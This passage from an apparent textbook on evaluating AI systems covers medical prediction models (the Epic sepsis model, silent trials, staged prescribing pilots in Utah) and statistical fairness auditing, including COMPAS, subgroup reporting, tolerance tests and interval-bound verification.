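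The effect of a change in disease prevalence is the easiest to calculate. In the earlier example, moving the model to a town with a tenth as much tuberculosis cut its positive predictive value from 50% to 8.3%, even though its sensitivity and specificity stayed at 90%. To get back to 50% there, the model would need a specificity of about 99.1%, which means cutting its false alarm rate from 10% to about 0.9%. Changing the threshold is unlikely to achieve that without causing the model to miss many more sick people.

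An early sign of this shift is a change in the share of people the model flags, which was 18% in the original test and would be about 11% in the new town. A clinic can see that difference within days, before any laboratory results come back. It can't tell from the flags alone whether the disease is less common or the model has become worse at finding it, so it still needs laboratory results for some of the people the model cleared.

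In practice, sensitivity and specificity rarely stay constant. People with the disease at a screening camp tend to be at an earlier stage than those who come to a hospital with a cough, so the model will probably miss more cases at the camp. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, describe two other changes that no test before release can fully anticipate. Users alter their behaviour in response to a system's outputs, and they find uses for it that its makers never planned.

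### The Epic sepsis model

Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model updated each patient's sepsis score throughout the stay so that staff could start treatment early. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 in its own documents.

In 2021, Wong, Otles and colleagues published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, an independent test on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan. The model's AUC was 0.63. At the threshold they studied, it missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) recount in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* that this was 67% of the cases, and that the model still raised alerts for 18% of all hospital patients. About 12% of the flagged stays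 involved sepsis.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports that later tests elsewhere gave AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. Epic's own figures were towards the top of that range. Besides the antibiotics, Wong and colleagues (2026), whose team shares some members with the earlier one, point to the labels Epic used as right answers, which did not come from clinical criteria.

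Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It replaced the original formula with a large set of decision trees, used a clinical definition of sepsis, and let each hospital retrain the model on its own past patients. Epic reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. Wong and colleagues then tested the new version on 227,091 visits at four health systems, all of which had retrained it first. To compare the health systems fairly, the researchers set the threshold at each so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

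| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Share with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

This time the developer's reported AUC held up. The new version also outperformed the old one on the same patients at all four systems, where the old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. This is good evidence that Epic improved the model. Epic counted more than 100 organisations still using the original in August 2025.

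The table also shows that a threshold chosen at one hospital may not suit another. Michigan needed a threshold as low as 14 to catch 60% of its sepsis cases, so a similar hospital using MetroHealth's threshold of 35 would catch well under 60%. MetroHealth had the least sepsis of the four, which by itself should have given it the lowest positive predictive value, but its higher specificity more than made up for that. A buyer could not have predicted these differences from Epic's documents. Wong and colleagues think the model does better when patients arrive with sepsis than when they develop it in hospital, and does worse on the complicated cases that large referral centres attract. They recommend that each hospital test the model on its own patients, but US health systems commonly adopt such tools without doing so.

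The 60% also leaves out some sepsis cases. Epic advises against relying on scores from a patient's first hour until a blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour and had no blood count yet. At Michigan this removed 30% of all sepsis cases. A warning might not have helped those patients much, because they were already very ill when they arrived. But if we count them as cases without a warning, the share that the model caught there drops from 60% to about 42%.

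### Running silently beside current practice

In a silent trial, the model runs on live patient data and stores its scores where staff can't see them, so care doesn't change. Some months later, the hospital compares the scores with what happened to the patients. Live data arrive late, incomplete and out of order, and tidy historical files tend to hide these problems. For example, if the model depends on a blood test that the laboratory usually reports after six hours, a silent trial will reveal the delay.

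Testing a model silently, without showing its alerts to clinicians, also keeps the alerts from affecting the outcomes used to judge it. Wong and colleagues tested the new Epic model after it had begun to send alerts, and their definition of sepsis depended partly on whether doctors ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert may prompt those orders and so help produce the diagnosis it predicted. They found no rise in recorded sepsis after the hospitals switched from the old version's alerts to the new one's, which is reassuring. They would have preferred to test both versions silently, but the hospitals relied on the alerts for care.

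Dutta and colleagues ran the model silently before Mass General Brigham decided whether to use it. At a threshold of 9, it detected 82% of sepsis cases, with a median warning time of 3.4 hours, and staff would have had to assess about nine patients for each true case. A week-by-week check found no decline in performance over the study period.

Their figures also show why an overall AUC can mislead. About two-thirds of the visits were by people who went home from the emergency department, and hardly any of them had sepsis. A model can raise its AUC a lot by ranking these people below the seriously ill. Among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department, the group in which doctors most need help, the AUC was 0.75, compared with 0.89 overall.

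Tuttle and colleagues found a bigger problem of this kind in a silent trial at Tufts Medicine, which covered 31,951 hospital visits. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, so a week-long stay generates hundreds. The usual evaluation reduces each stay to one score. For patients who developed sepsis, Tuttle and colleagues used the highest score in the eight hours before it began, and for everyone else they used the highest score of the whole stay. This method gave an AUC of 0.86 and about six false alarms for each true one.

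The researchers argue that this method makes the model look more accurate than it is. It ignores earlier false alarms in patients who later developed sepsis. Patients with sepsis also stayed for a median of nearly seven days, while most of those without it left within hours and so had less time to set off a false alarm. The researchers therefore also evaluated the scores hour by hour, checking whether sepsis followed within eight hours of each one. The AUC fell to 0.62, and there were 24 false alarms for each true one.

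The hour-by-hour figure is probably closer to what a nurse would experience, but it isn't conclusive. Tufts used the supplied model without retraining it. Dutta and colleagues used a retrained version and a somewhat different calculation, and got 0.84 for predictions over the next eight hours. Wong and colleagues got between 0.75 and 0.85 over the next twelve, which still meant 21 to 35 alerts for every case. Tuttle and colleagues acknowledge that their method also depends on choices, such as the length of the window.

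Wong and colleagues advise hospitals to mute repeat alerts, because an eight-hour mute greatly reduced interruptions. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUC fell to 0.53, close to chance. In their explanation, patients who go on to develop sepsis often set off an early alarm, and the mute then blocks the later, well-timed alert. This finding comes from one hospital group and may not hold for a retrained model. Still, a hospital that plans to mute alerts should test the muted version, because that is the version its staff will use.

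A silent trial can't show whether staff would respond to the alerts or whether responding would help patients. None of these three studies was designed to measure an effect on deaths.

### Releasing in stages

Once people start to act on the outputs, the developer can limit the damage from any remaining errors by checking every decision at first and relaxing the checks as evidence builds up. For example, in October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which software from Nolla Health writes initial acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, choosing from a short list of skin treatments. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages of review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. Physicians then review decisions afterwards until the 500th patient, and check a weekly sample from then on.

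The legal basis is the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) and Nolla. The state is in effect allowing an experiment by relaxing certain rules for 12 months from the day the software becomes available. The agreement "does not constitute an endorsement or approval" by the state, so it does not certify that the software is safe. Nolla submitted the safety protocol as part of its application, and the agreement binds the company to follow it. Any change needs written consent from all parties. Nolla may not use its terms of service to escape liability for physical harm from the software's outputs, and state-vetted auditors can check its statistics.

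How much can the first 100 patients establish? Suppose the software makes an error with probability *p* in each case, independently of the others. The chance of *n* correct cases in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If we look for the error rate at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time, we get

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and 3/*n* is the 95% upper bound on the error rate after *n* trials without a failure.

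| Cases in a row without an error | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% (1 in 10,000) |

If physicians found nothing wrong with the first 100 prescriptions, the true error rate could still be about 3%. That may be tolerable for a mild skin cream, but it would not be for a drug that can kill. To rule out an error rate above 1 in 10,000, a developer would need about 30,000 cases without an error, or roughly 47,000 cases if one error occurred.

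The rule also assumes that the reviewers catch every error. A physician who approves dozens of sensible prescriptions in a row may start to skim. If reviewers notice only half the errors, 100 clean reviews put the upper bound on the error rate at 6%. The rule further assumes that the first 100 patients resemble the later ones, which is doubtful if the earliest customers are young and otherwise healthy.

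Reviewing a set number of patients is also not enough to justify relaxing the checks, because the reviewers may have found errors. Another Utah pilot sets explicit pass marks. Software from Legion renews existing prescriptions and refers patients to a clinician if they show signs of suicidal thoughts, mania or pregnancy. The Utah Department of Commerce requires physicians to review the first 250 requests before they reach the pharmacy, and the software passes only if they agree with more than 98% of its decisions. Physicians review the next 1,000 requests after they reach the pharmacy, and the pass mark rises to more than 99%. After that, random samples are reviewed every month.

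To pass the first stage, Legion can have at most four disagreements in 250. Software with a true disagreement rate of 3% would still pass about one time in eight by luck. The second stage, which allows at most nine disagreements in 1,000, removes much of this risk. With nine disagreements, the Wilson interval for the true rate runs from about 0.5% to 1.7%.

Agreement with a physician is an imperfect measure of safety because physicians also disagree with each other. An earlier Utah pilot uses software from Doctronic to renew prescriptions. Early data in slides from the State of Utah indicate that reviewers agreed with the software about as often as they agreed with each other, that the software erred mostly towards caution, and that the disagreements generally carried mild risk. This is about the best result the measure can give, but it would not reveal a mistake that the software and the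 physicians both make. The state also removed one drug from the pilot's list and arranged for a third party to validate the reported data.

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the Doctronic pilot. Officials replied a day later in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

Once a pilot reaches the sampling stage, which faults physicians can find depends on the sample size. Suppose they check 20 prescriptions a week. If an update makes one prescription in ten wrong, they have an 88% chance of seeing at least one bad one in the first week. If one in 1,000 has always been wrong, the chance is 2% a week, and on average they would wait almost a year to see the first. The developer has to rely on reports from patients and pharmacists for errors that rare.

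## Testing whether errors fall unequally on different groups

If a tenth of a clinic's patients belong to some group, a weekly sample of 20 prescriptions will include about two of theirs. An error that affects only that group could go unnoticed for months, so testers have to look for such errors deliberately. They choose which groups and which harm to test for, choose a measure, find out who belongs to each group, check that each group has enough cases, run the test, and try to explain any gap. Researchers have argued most about which measure to use, but in published tests of medical software the more common problem is that nobody reports results by group.

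### Choosing the groups and the harm

The tuberculosis company might start with sex and age, then add HIV and past tuberculosis, since false alarms are more frequent where both are common. It should also consider combinations of these traits, because a model can work well for women overall and for older people overall but badly for older women. Combining two sexes, four age bands and five ethnic groups makes 40 groups, most of them small.

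Testing only the groups where one expects trouble is risky. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) points out that models do not necessarily learn the same biases as people. It recommends reporting patients' demographics even when there is no medical reason to expect a difference.

The harm each type of error causes determines which errors matter most. In tuberculosis screening, a missed case leaves a sick person untreated and their family exposed, while a false alarm leads to a sputum test, so differences in sensitivity between groups matter most. In a criminal court, a false alarm may keep someone in jail who would not have committed another crime.

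### Three kinds of equality

*Equal selection rates* means that the system flags or shortlists the same share of each group. Testers need only the system's decisions to check this, so they can do it before anyone knows which decisions were right. The impact ratio for hiring tools compares selection rates in this way. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) considers equal selection rates suitable for employment and university admissions, where the law may require them, but hard to justify for predicting crime. They are also hard to justify when screening for a disease that is more common in one group. If 10% of the men and 5% of the women at a screening camp have tuberculosis, flagging equal shares of both will tend to miss sick men or send healthy women for needless tests.

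*Equal error rates* means that the false-negative rate and the false-positive rate are each the same across groups. The false-negative rate is the share of true cases that the system misses (1 − sensitivity), and the false-positive rate is the share of non-cases that it flags (1 − specificity). The argument for this measure is that people with the same true outcome should face the same risk of being misclassified. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, note that if people who will not reoffend get higher scores in one group than in another, those with the higher scores have done nothing to warrant them.

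*Equal calibration* means that a given score corresponds to the same observed frequency in each group. Suppose 70% of the men with a certain score turn out to be ill, but only 50% of the women. A doctor who knows this has a reason to treat the same score differently for men and women, and one who doesn't will misjudge the women's risk. For a system that only answers yes or no, the counterpart is equal positive predictive value. Chouldechova explains that a well-calibrated score can still have unequal predictive value once a threshold turns it into a yes-or-no answer, because the people above the threshold may have higher scores in one group than in the other.

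In the best-known dispute over these measures, both sides made broadly correct claims about COMPAS, a program that scores US criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high-risk. COMPAS's maker, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was equally likely to be right for both groups.

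### Why the measures conflict

Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 people. The share of true cases, called the base rate, is 50% in group A and 30% in group B. A system has a false-negative rate of 30% and a positive predictive value of 70% in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 500 | 300 |
| True cases flagged | 350 | 210 |
| All people flagged | 500 | 300 |
| Non-cases flagged | 150 | 90 |
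| False-positive rate | 150 / 500 = 30% | 90 / 700 = 12.9% |

Once we fix the first two measures, we have no freedom left to choose the third. Group A has more true cases, so the system flags more people there, and 30% of those flags are wrong. These wrong flags also fall on a smaller number of non-cases. Chouldechova gives the general relation:

FPR = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR),

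where FPR and FNR are the false-positive and false-negative rates, PPV is the positive predictive value and *p* is the base rate. If PPV and FNR are equal in two groups and *p* differs, FPR has to differ too, unless the system makes no errors.

A developer could instead raise group B's false-positive rate to 30% by flagging 120 more people who are not true cases. That would equalise both error rates, but only half of the flags in group B would be correct, compared with 70% in group A. Selection rates also differ in the original version, at 50% for group A and 30% for group B.

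Chouldechova used the formula to explain the COMPAS dispute. In data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. If COMPAS had the same predictive value and false-negative rate for both groups, those base rates would make the false-positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. The actual gap was wider, at least partly because COMPAS had a lower false-negative rate for Black defendants, which the formula links to a higher false-positive rate.

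Kleinberg and colleagues independently proved a similar result for scores, with no threshold involved. Let *a* be the average score of the non-cases and *b* the average score of the true cases, and suppose that both are the same in the two groups. If the scores are calibrated, the average score in each group equals its base rate, so

*p* = *p* × *b* + (1 − *p*) × *a*, which gives *p* / (1 − *p*) = *a* / (1 − *b*).

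The right-hand side is the same for both groups, so their base rates must be the same. The only exception is perfect prediction, where every non-case scores 0 and every true case scores 1, which makes the fraction on the right undefined. The proof does not depend on how anyone arrives at the scores, so it also applies to scores assigned by a panel of judges or doctors.

### When the conflict matters

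One reply is that exact equality is unnecessary. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Possibility of Fairness* that a difference of 2, 5 or even 10 percentage points may be acceptable, depending on the use. They found that many models can have nearly equal false-positive rates, false-negative rates and predictive values across groups, even when base rates differ moderately, and confirmed this on five real data sets. Near-equality was often easier to achieve when the system could select only a few people, for example to fill a fixed number of interview slots.

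For example, suppose two groups have base rates of 50% and 40%, and the tolerance is 5 points on each measure. If their predictive values are 72.5% and 67.5% and their false-negative rates are 32.5% and 27.5%, the formula gives false-positive rates of 25.6% and 23.3%, so all three measures are within the tolerance. If the second group's base rate is instead 30% and the other inputs stay the same, its false-positive rate is 15.0%, and the gap of more than 10 points exceeds the tolerance.

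This is consistent with the work of Kleinberg and colleagues, who also proved that near-equality on all their conditions requires either nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. A more accurate model can come closer to equality. With a predictive value of 90% and a false-negative rate of 10% in both groups, base rates of 50% and 30% give false-positive rates of 10% and 4.3%, a much smaller gap than the original 30% and 12.9%. Developers can also search directly for the best compromise. In *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*, a 2022 study from LinkedIn, Hsu, Nandy and colleagues adjusted the outputs of finished models to bring the groups' selection rates, error rates and predictive values closer together simultaneously, with little loss of performance.

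Another reply is to apply different measures at different stages. A hospital could give doctors a calibrated score and then set thresholds for follow-up that equalise the error rates. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) credits Reich and Vijaykumar with showing when this is possible. This approach does not remove the conflict between error rates and the predictive value of the flags, and separate thresholds have the legal and practical drawbacks described earlier. The same paper points out that the conflict may not take the same form when a model predicts an amount, such as days in hospital, instead of a yes or no.

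A more theoretical reply is that base rates can change. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) models people who decide whether to comply with a rule partly based on how the system treats them. In this model, some decision rule can equalize both error rates and predictive values across groups. The result might matter for tax compliance or loan repayment, but it helps little when the system predicts a disease that people do not choose to have.

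When base rates differ a lot between groups and the model is only fairly accurate, as in many medical and legal uses, someone has to choose which fairness measure to prioritize. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests matching the measure to the decision. Equal false-negative rates may matter most for a screening test that leads to a second look, equal false-positive rates for a decision to detain someone, and calibration for a score that a doctor interprets. In the book's simulation of 20,000 people, with a calibrated score and base rates of 50% and 30%, the groups' error rates were unequal at every common threshold, so changing the threshold would not have removed the need to choose.

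*The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves that no finite checklist of fairness criteria can certify a model as fair, although approximate fairness remains possible. As with accuracy, a company should therefore name its measure before the test. Otherwise, it can probably find one on which its system appears to treat groups equally.

### How an average can hide a group

In the tuberculosis example, the model missed 20 of the 200 sick people. If 20 of those 200 belonged to one group, the model could have missed all of them and no one else. Its sensitivity would then be 0% for that group and 100% for everyone else.

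In general, if the overall sensitivity is *S* and the group makes up a share *x* of the true cases, the lowest sensitivity the group could have is

1 − (1 − *S*) / *x*,

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. The fraction is the total number of misses divided by the number of true cases in the group, which is the group's miss rate if every miss falls there. With *S* at 90%, the floor is 80% for a group with half of the true cases and 0% for a group with a tenth of them.

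Walston and colleagues applied this formula to Lunit Insight CXR, a commercial program for chest X-rays. The program's average sensitivity across 27 studies was 84%, and women made up 47% of the patients on average, so its sensitivity for women could be as low as 66%. This calculation uses women's share of all patients to approximate their share of patients with disease. If women were only 35% of patients with disease, the lowest possible figure would be 54%. These figures are worst cases rather than estimates, and nothing suggests that the program does this badly for women, but a buyer who sees only the overall 84% can't rule it out.

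The floor is unnecessary when results for each group are available. Walston and colleagues checked how many of 545 studies of 252 commercial radiology products published such results. They looked for sex, age, and race or ethnicity, the three demographic details that researchers report most often.

| What the study reported | Studies (of 545) |
|---|---|
| Number of patients by sex, age, or race or ethnicity | 392 |
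| Product's performance for any such group | 83 |
| Both, for the same groups | 77 |

So most of these researchers knew the make-up of their test set but did not publish separate results for each group. Only eight studies reported both the number of patients and the performance by race or ethnicity. Reporting has not clearly improved over time: the odds that a study reported group performance rose by an estimated 4% per year, with a 95% interval from a 4% fall to a 13% rise. Funding from the manufacturer made no clear difference to whether a study reported group performance.

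One author designed and carried out the review, which covers only published studies found by November 2024. Makers may have given regulators results broken down by group that they never published. The review cannot establish how many of the products are biased, because that would require the missing results.

### When the group data are missing

Testers often don't know who belongs to which group. Patients and job applicants may decline to say, privacy rules may prevent an organisation from asking, or an old database may have no field for it. People whose group is unknown may differ from the rest, so leaving them out can distort the result.

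In an invented example, an employer has 1,000 applicants, of whom 380 are recorded as women, 380 are recorded as men and 240 have no gender recorded. It shortlists 38 of the women, 38 of the men and none of the others. Among applicants whose gender is recorded, women and men are both shortlisted at a rate of 10%, so the impact ratio is 1. But if the other 240 are all women, the employer has shortlisted 38 of 620 women, or 6.1%, and the impact ratio is 0.61. A tester who reports both ratios at least shows how much the result depends on the missing data.

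Walston and colleagues consider it impractical to demand more complete records, because patients have a right to privacy. They suggest that researchers clearly label the cases where a patient's group is unknown and run a second test on a benchmark data set in which the patients' groups are known. A gap between groups on the benchmark may indicate that the model's training data lacked some group. The second test doesn't measure the gap among the clinic's own patients, who may differ from those in the benchmark.

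### The audit of an employment agency

The records of Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency, also have many blanks, with 24% of entries lacking the candidate's gender. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, audited the records for September 2017 to September 2022, which consist of about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy. The agency's staff search for candidates on TalentClue, a commercial platform, review the profiles it returns, and send employers a shortlist.

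Women were 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The shortlists looked less equal when Galdón-Clavell grouped the vacancies by salary and hours.

| Vacancies | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Women's rate / men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
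| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

Women did as well as men for part-time and low-paid jobs, and worse for the others. The age group with the widest gap was 46 to 55, where the agency shortlisted 10.4% of women and 13.3% of men. No candidates over 55 appeared in the data, although people over 55 make up 15.6% of the city's workforce. The agency may have failed to reach them, or someone may have removed them from the data. Comparing shortlisting rates cannot show that a whole group is missing, so Galdón-Clavell also compared the candidates with official labour statistics.

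The reassuring overall figure measures hiring and the others measure shortlisting, which partly explains the contrast. One person can appear in many pairings, but the significance tests treat each pairing as separate, which probably makes the results look more certain than they are. The records contain no qualifications or work experience, and Galdón-Clavell acknowledges that they cannot show whether the gaps come from the platform, the staff or the mix of candidates. She works at Eticas, a company that audits AI systems, and recommends continuous monitoring, which could bring such companies more work.

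The audit's result would also have depended on its date. The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates shrank from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. Shortlisting rates for everyone roughly halved over the same period, so it is unclear whether the process became fairer or just more competitive.

### How many cases a group needs

In Barcelona, 3.5% of pairings with non-binary candidates led to a shortlist, compared with 11.9% for men. The figure for non-binary candidates is based on 285 pairings, about ten of which led to a shortlist. Galdón-Clavell treats the gap as an indication only.

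Small samples are as much of a problem when a group's result looks good. If the tuberculosis model catches 18 of 20 sick people in a group, the earlier Wilson interval of 69.9% to 97.2% applies, so the model could be missing about 30% of the group's cases.

Walston and colleagues used the same interval to work out how many patients a tuberculosis study needs. The study needs at least 139 people with the disease in each group to measure a sensitivity of about 90% to within 5 percentage points. If 10% of those tested have the disease, a comparison by sex needs about 1,400 men and 1,400 women. By this standard, 14 of the 21 tuberculosis data sets they examined may be too small for that comparison. A comparison by ethnicity would usually be harder, because some of the groups are much smaller.

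Even 139 is a generous minimum. It suffices to measure one group's sensitivity, but comparing two groups takes more, because both figures are uncertain. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true sensitivities *p*₁ and *p*₂ at the usual 5% significance level, a standard approximation for the number of sick people in each group is

*n* ≈ 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

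For sensitivities of 90% and 85%, this gives about 680 people with tuberculosis in each group. At a prevalence of 10%, the company would have to test about 6,800 people in each group. It can reduce the total by recruiting extra patients known to have tuberculosis, but then the test no longer measures predictive value at a real camp, and those patients may be more seriously ill than the ones a camp would find.

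### Testing a gap against a tolerance

With enough data, a tester will find a slight difference between almost any two groups, so it is more useful to test whether the gap exceeds a tolerance set in advance. Two papers from 2026 offer methods for this. Both use empirical likelihood, which measures how well the data fit a proposed gap without assuming that they follow a particular distribution.

Suppose the tuberculosis company has established that its model catches 90% of sick men, and it will accept a sensitivity for women up to 5 points lower. In the test, the model catches 80% of sick women. If that is 16 out of 20, a simple calculation shows that the true gap could still be zero. If it is 400 out of 500, the same calculation shows with 95% confidence that the gap is at least 7 points, which is more than the company will accept.

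Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, flag groups in this way and correct for the number of groups tested. Without it, someone who tests 20 groups at the 5% level, when none has a real problem, has a 64% chance of flagging at least one if the tests are independent. The method uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which ranks the groups by the strength of the evidence and sets a stricter standard when few of them stand out. This keeps the expected share of false flags among all flags below a chosen level. The proof requires groups that do not overlap, so it would not cover a test of women, older people and older women together.

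The same paper proposes a "certificate of fairness", which a model receives if the test finds no significant difference from zero. This is a weak guarantee because a test with only 20 sick women would often find no significant difference, so a company could improve its chances of a certificate by testing fewer people. A buyer who wants evidence that the gap is small needs an upper bound on the gap that is below the tolerance. If the model is equally sensitive for both sexes, the company needs to test about 220 sick women to have an 80% chance of showing that the gap is under 5 points.

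In a later paper, *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026) distinguish two purposes. A regulator who wants to declare a violation formally should rarely accuse a company wrongly, while a team looking for early warnings should rarely miss a problem. They provide a strict test for the regulator and two more sensitive ones for the team. In one simulation of 26 groups with about 38 people each, half of the groups exceeded the tolerance by a moderate amount. The strict test found 19% of these violations, and on average 4% of its flags were false. Even the most sensitive test found only 58%, and on average 16% of its flags were false.

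Tang and colleagues also applied their tests to 2,174 defendants whom COMPAS had rated as higher-risk. They found with 90% confidence that this rating was correct at least 2.5 percentage points more often for Black defendants than for white ones. That gap exceeds a tolerance of 1 point but not one of 3 points, so whether it is acceptable depends on the choice of tolerance, which statistics cannot determine. The method also assumes that the figure for white defendants is almost exact. Here it was estimated from the same data, so the confidence in the 2.5-point figure is probably somewhat overstated.

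### Explaining a gap, or its absence

A gap between groups does not by itself show that something is wrong with the model, because one group may have more cases that are hard to detect. Suppose a model catches 95% of advanced tuberculosis and 70% of early tuberculosis, in men and women alike. If 80% of the sick men but only 40% of the sick women have advanced disease, the model's sensitivity is 90% for men and 80% for women. The tester can check this explanation by reweighting the women's results to the men's mix of early and advanced disease, which removes the gap. The model still misses a larger share of sick women, but the company now knows that it should improve the model on early disease and that collecting more X-rays of women with advanced disease would not help.

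Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, show that such gaps are to be expected, because even the best possible model generally performs differently on groups that differ in health or circumstances. Equal performance is therefore an unreliable sign of fairness. They recommend comparisons that control for these differences, alongside the ordinary results for each group. Both kinds of comparison can mislead if the data systematically leave out some people, for example because poorer patients never got an X-ray. Testers then have to state what they think caused the omission, since they cannot determine this from the data alone.

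Some causes of a gap between groups are acceptable and others are not. A bank may refuse more women because of their lower incomes or because they are women, and the usual measures do not separate the two. *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (Kareem and Çeliktaş, 2026) describes a test in which an institution publishes a diagram of causes in advance and marks which ones are permitted. The test then estimates how many decisions would change if a person's gender had its effect only through the forbidden causes. In simulated loan applications with direct discrimination, the estimate was 43%. It fell to 1.2% when the diagram omitted the direct link between gender and approval, so the test missed the discrimination. An institution that draws its own diagram could therefore hide a problem, intentionally or not. The evidence also comes mostly from synthetic data.

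Equal results across groups need explaining too, because the recorded answers used in the test may be biased. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues published a study of a commercial program that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The program predicted each patient's future medical costs as a stand-in for medical need. According to *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, it predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients. A test of calibration against cost would therefore have found nothing wrong. But Black patients had less access to care, so their care cost less than that of equally ill white patients, and the program ranked them as less needy.

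According to *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service*, correcting the program would have raised Black patients' share of those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes that the study covered one program at one academic medical centre, so the figures may not hold elsewhere. But the same problem can arise wherever a convenient record is used in place of what matters. The COMPAS data might have this problem, since an arrest is not the same as a crime.

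Hiring records can mislead similarly, because they show whom employers chose, not who would have done the job well. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites work by Sariola and colleagues, who resampled hiring data so that the groups had equal base rates. The usual measures then suggested parity, but the team still found a disparity of about 10% when it used data from audit studies. In these studies, researchers typically send employers matched applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent group.

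No fairness measure can detect this kind of error if it relies on the same biased record. Testers need a second, more direct record of the outcome, such as the number of a patient's active chronic conditions. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* includes a check at the first stage, when developers define the model, of whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. Checking then saves work, because a developer who changes the target after the final test has to train and test the model again.

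## Mathematical guarantees about a model's behaviour

A mathematical guarantee can cover inputs that nobody has tried, whereas a test covers only the cases in it, however well chosen. The guarantee is exact, but it is usually narrower than what a buyer wants to know.

### Proof over a range of inputs

Suppose a tiny model takes two measurements from a patient, *a* and *b*, computes ReLU(2*a* − *b*), and flags the patient if the result is above 1. ReLU, a function common in neural networks, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The measuring device is imprecise, so for one patient *a* could be anywhere from 0.9 to 1.1 and *b* from 0.4 to 0.6. Testing a few values in those ranges would not rule out an unexpected result at an untested value.

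Interval bounds do rule it out. The smallest possible value of 2*a* − *b* is 2 × 0.9 − 0.6 = 1.2, and the largest is 2 × 1.1 − 0.4 = 1.8. Both are positive, so ReLU does not change them. The output therefore lies in [1.2, 1.8], and the model flags this patient whatever the exact measurements are. The proof assumes only that the measurements are within the ranges.

A program called a verifier repeats this calculation for every layer of a network. It is cheap, but the bounds can come out much too wide. Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a small network:

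*y* = 1 − 0.1 × ReLU(*x*₁ + 6*x*₂) − 0.1 × ReLU(*x*₁ − 6*x*₂),

where *x*₁ runs from 0 to 8 and *x*₂ from −1 to 1. Each ReLU can reach 14, so interval bounds put the lowest output at 1 − 1.4 − 1.4 = −1.8. But the first reaches 14 only when *x*₂ is 1 and the second only when *x*₂ is −1, which can't both happen. The true minimum is −0.6. Someone trying to prove that the output never falls below −1 would fail, although the claim is true.

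Verifiers get around this by splitting the range into pieces and bounding each one separately:

| Pieces that the range of *x*₂ is cut into | Lowest output the bounds allow |
|---|---|
| 1 | −1.8 |
| 2 | −1.2 |
| 4 | −0.9 |

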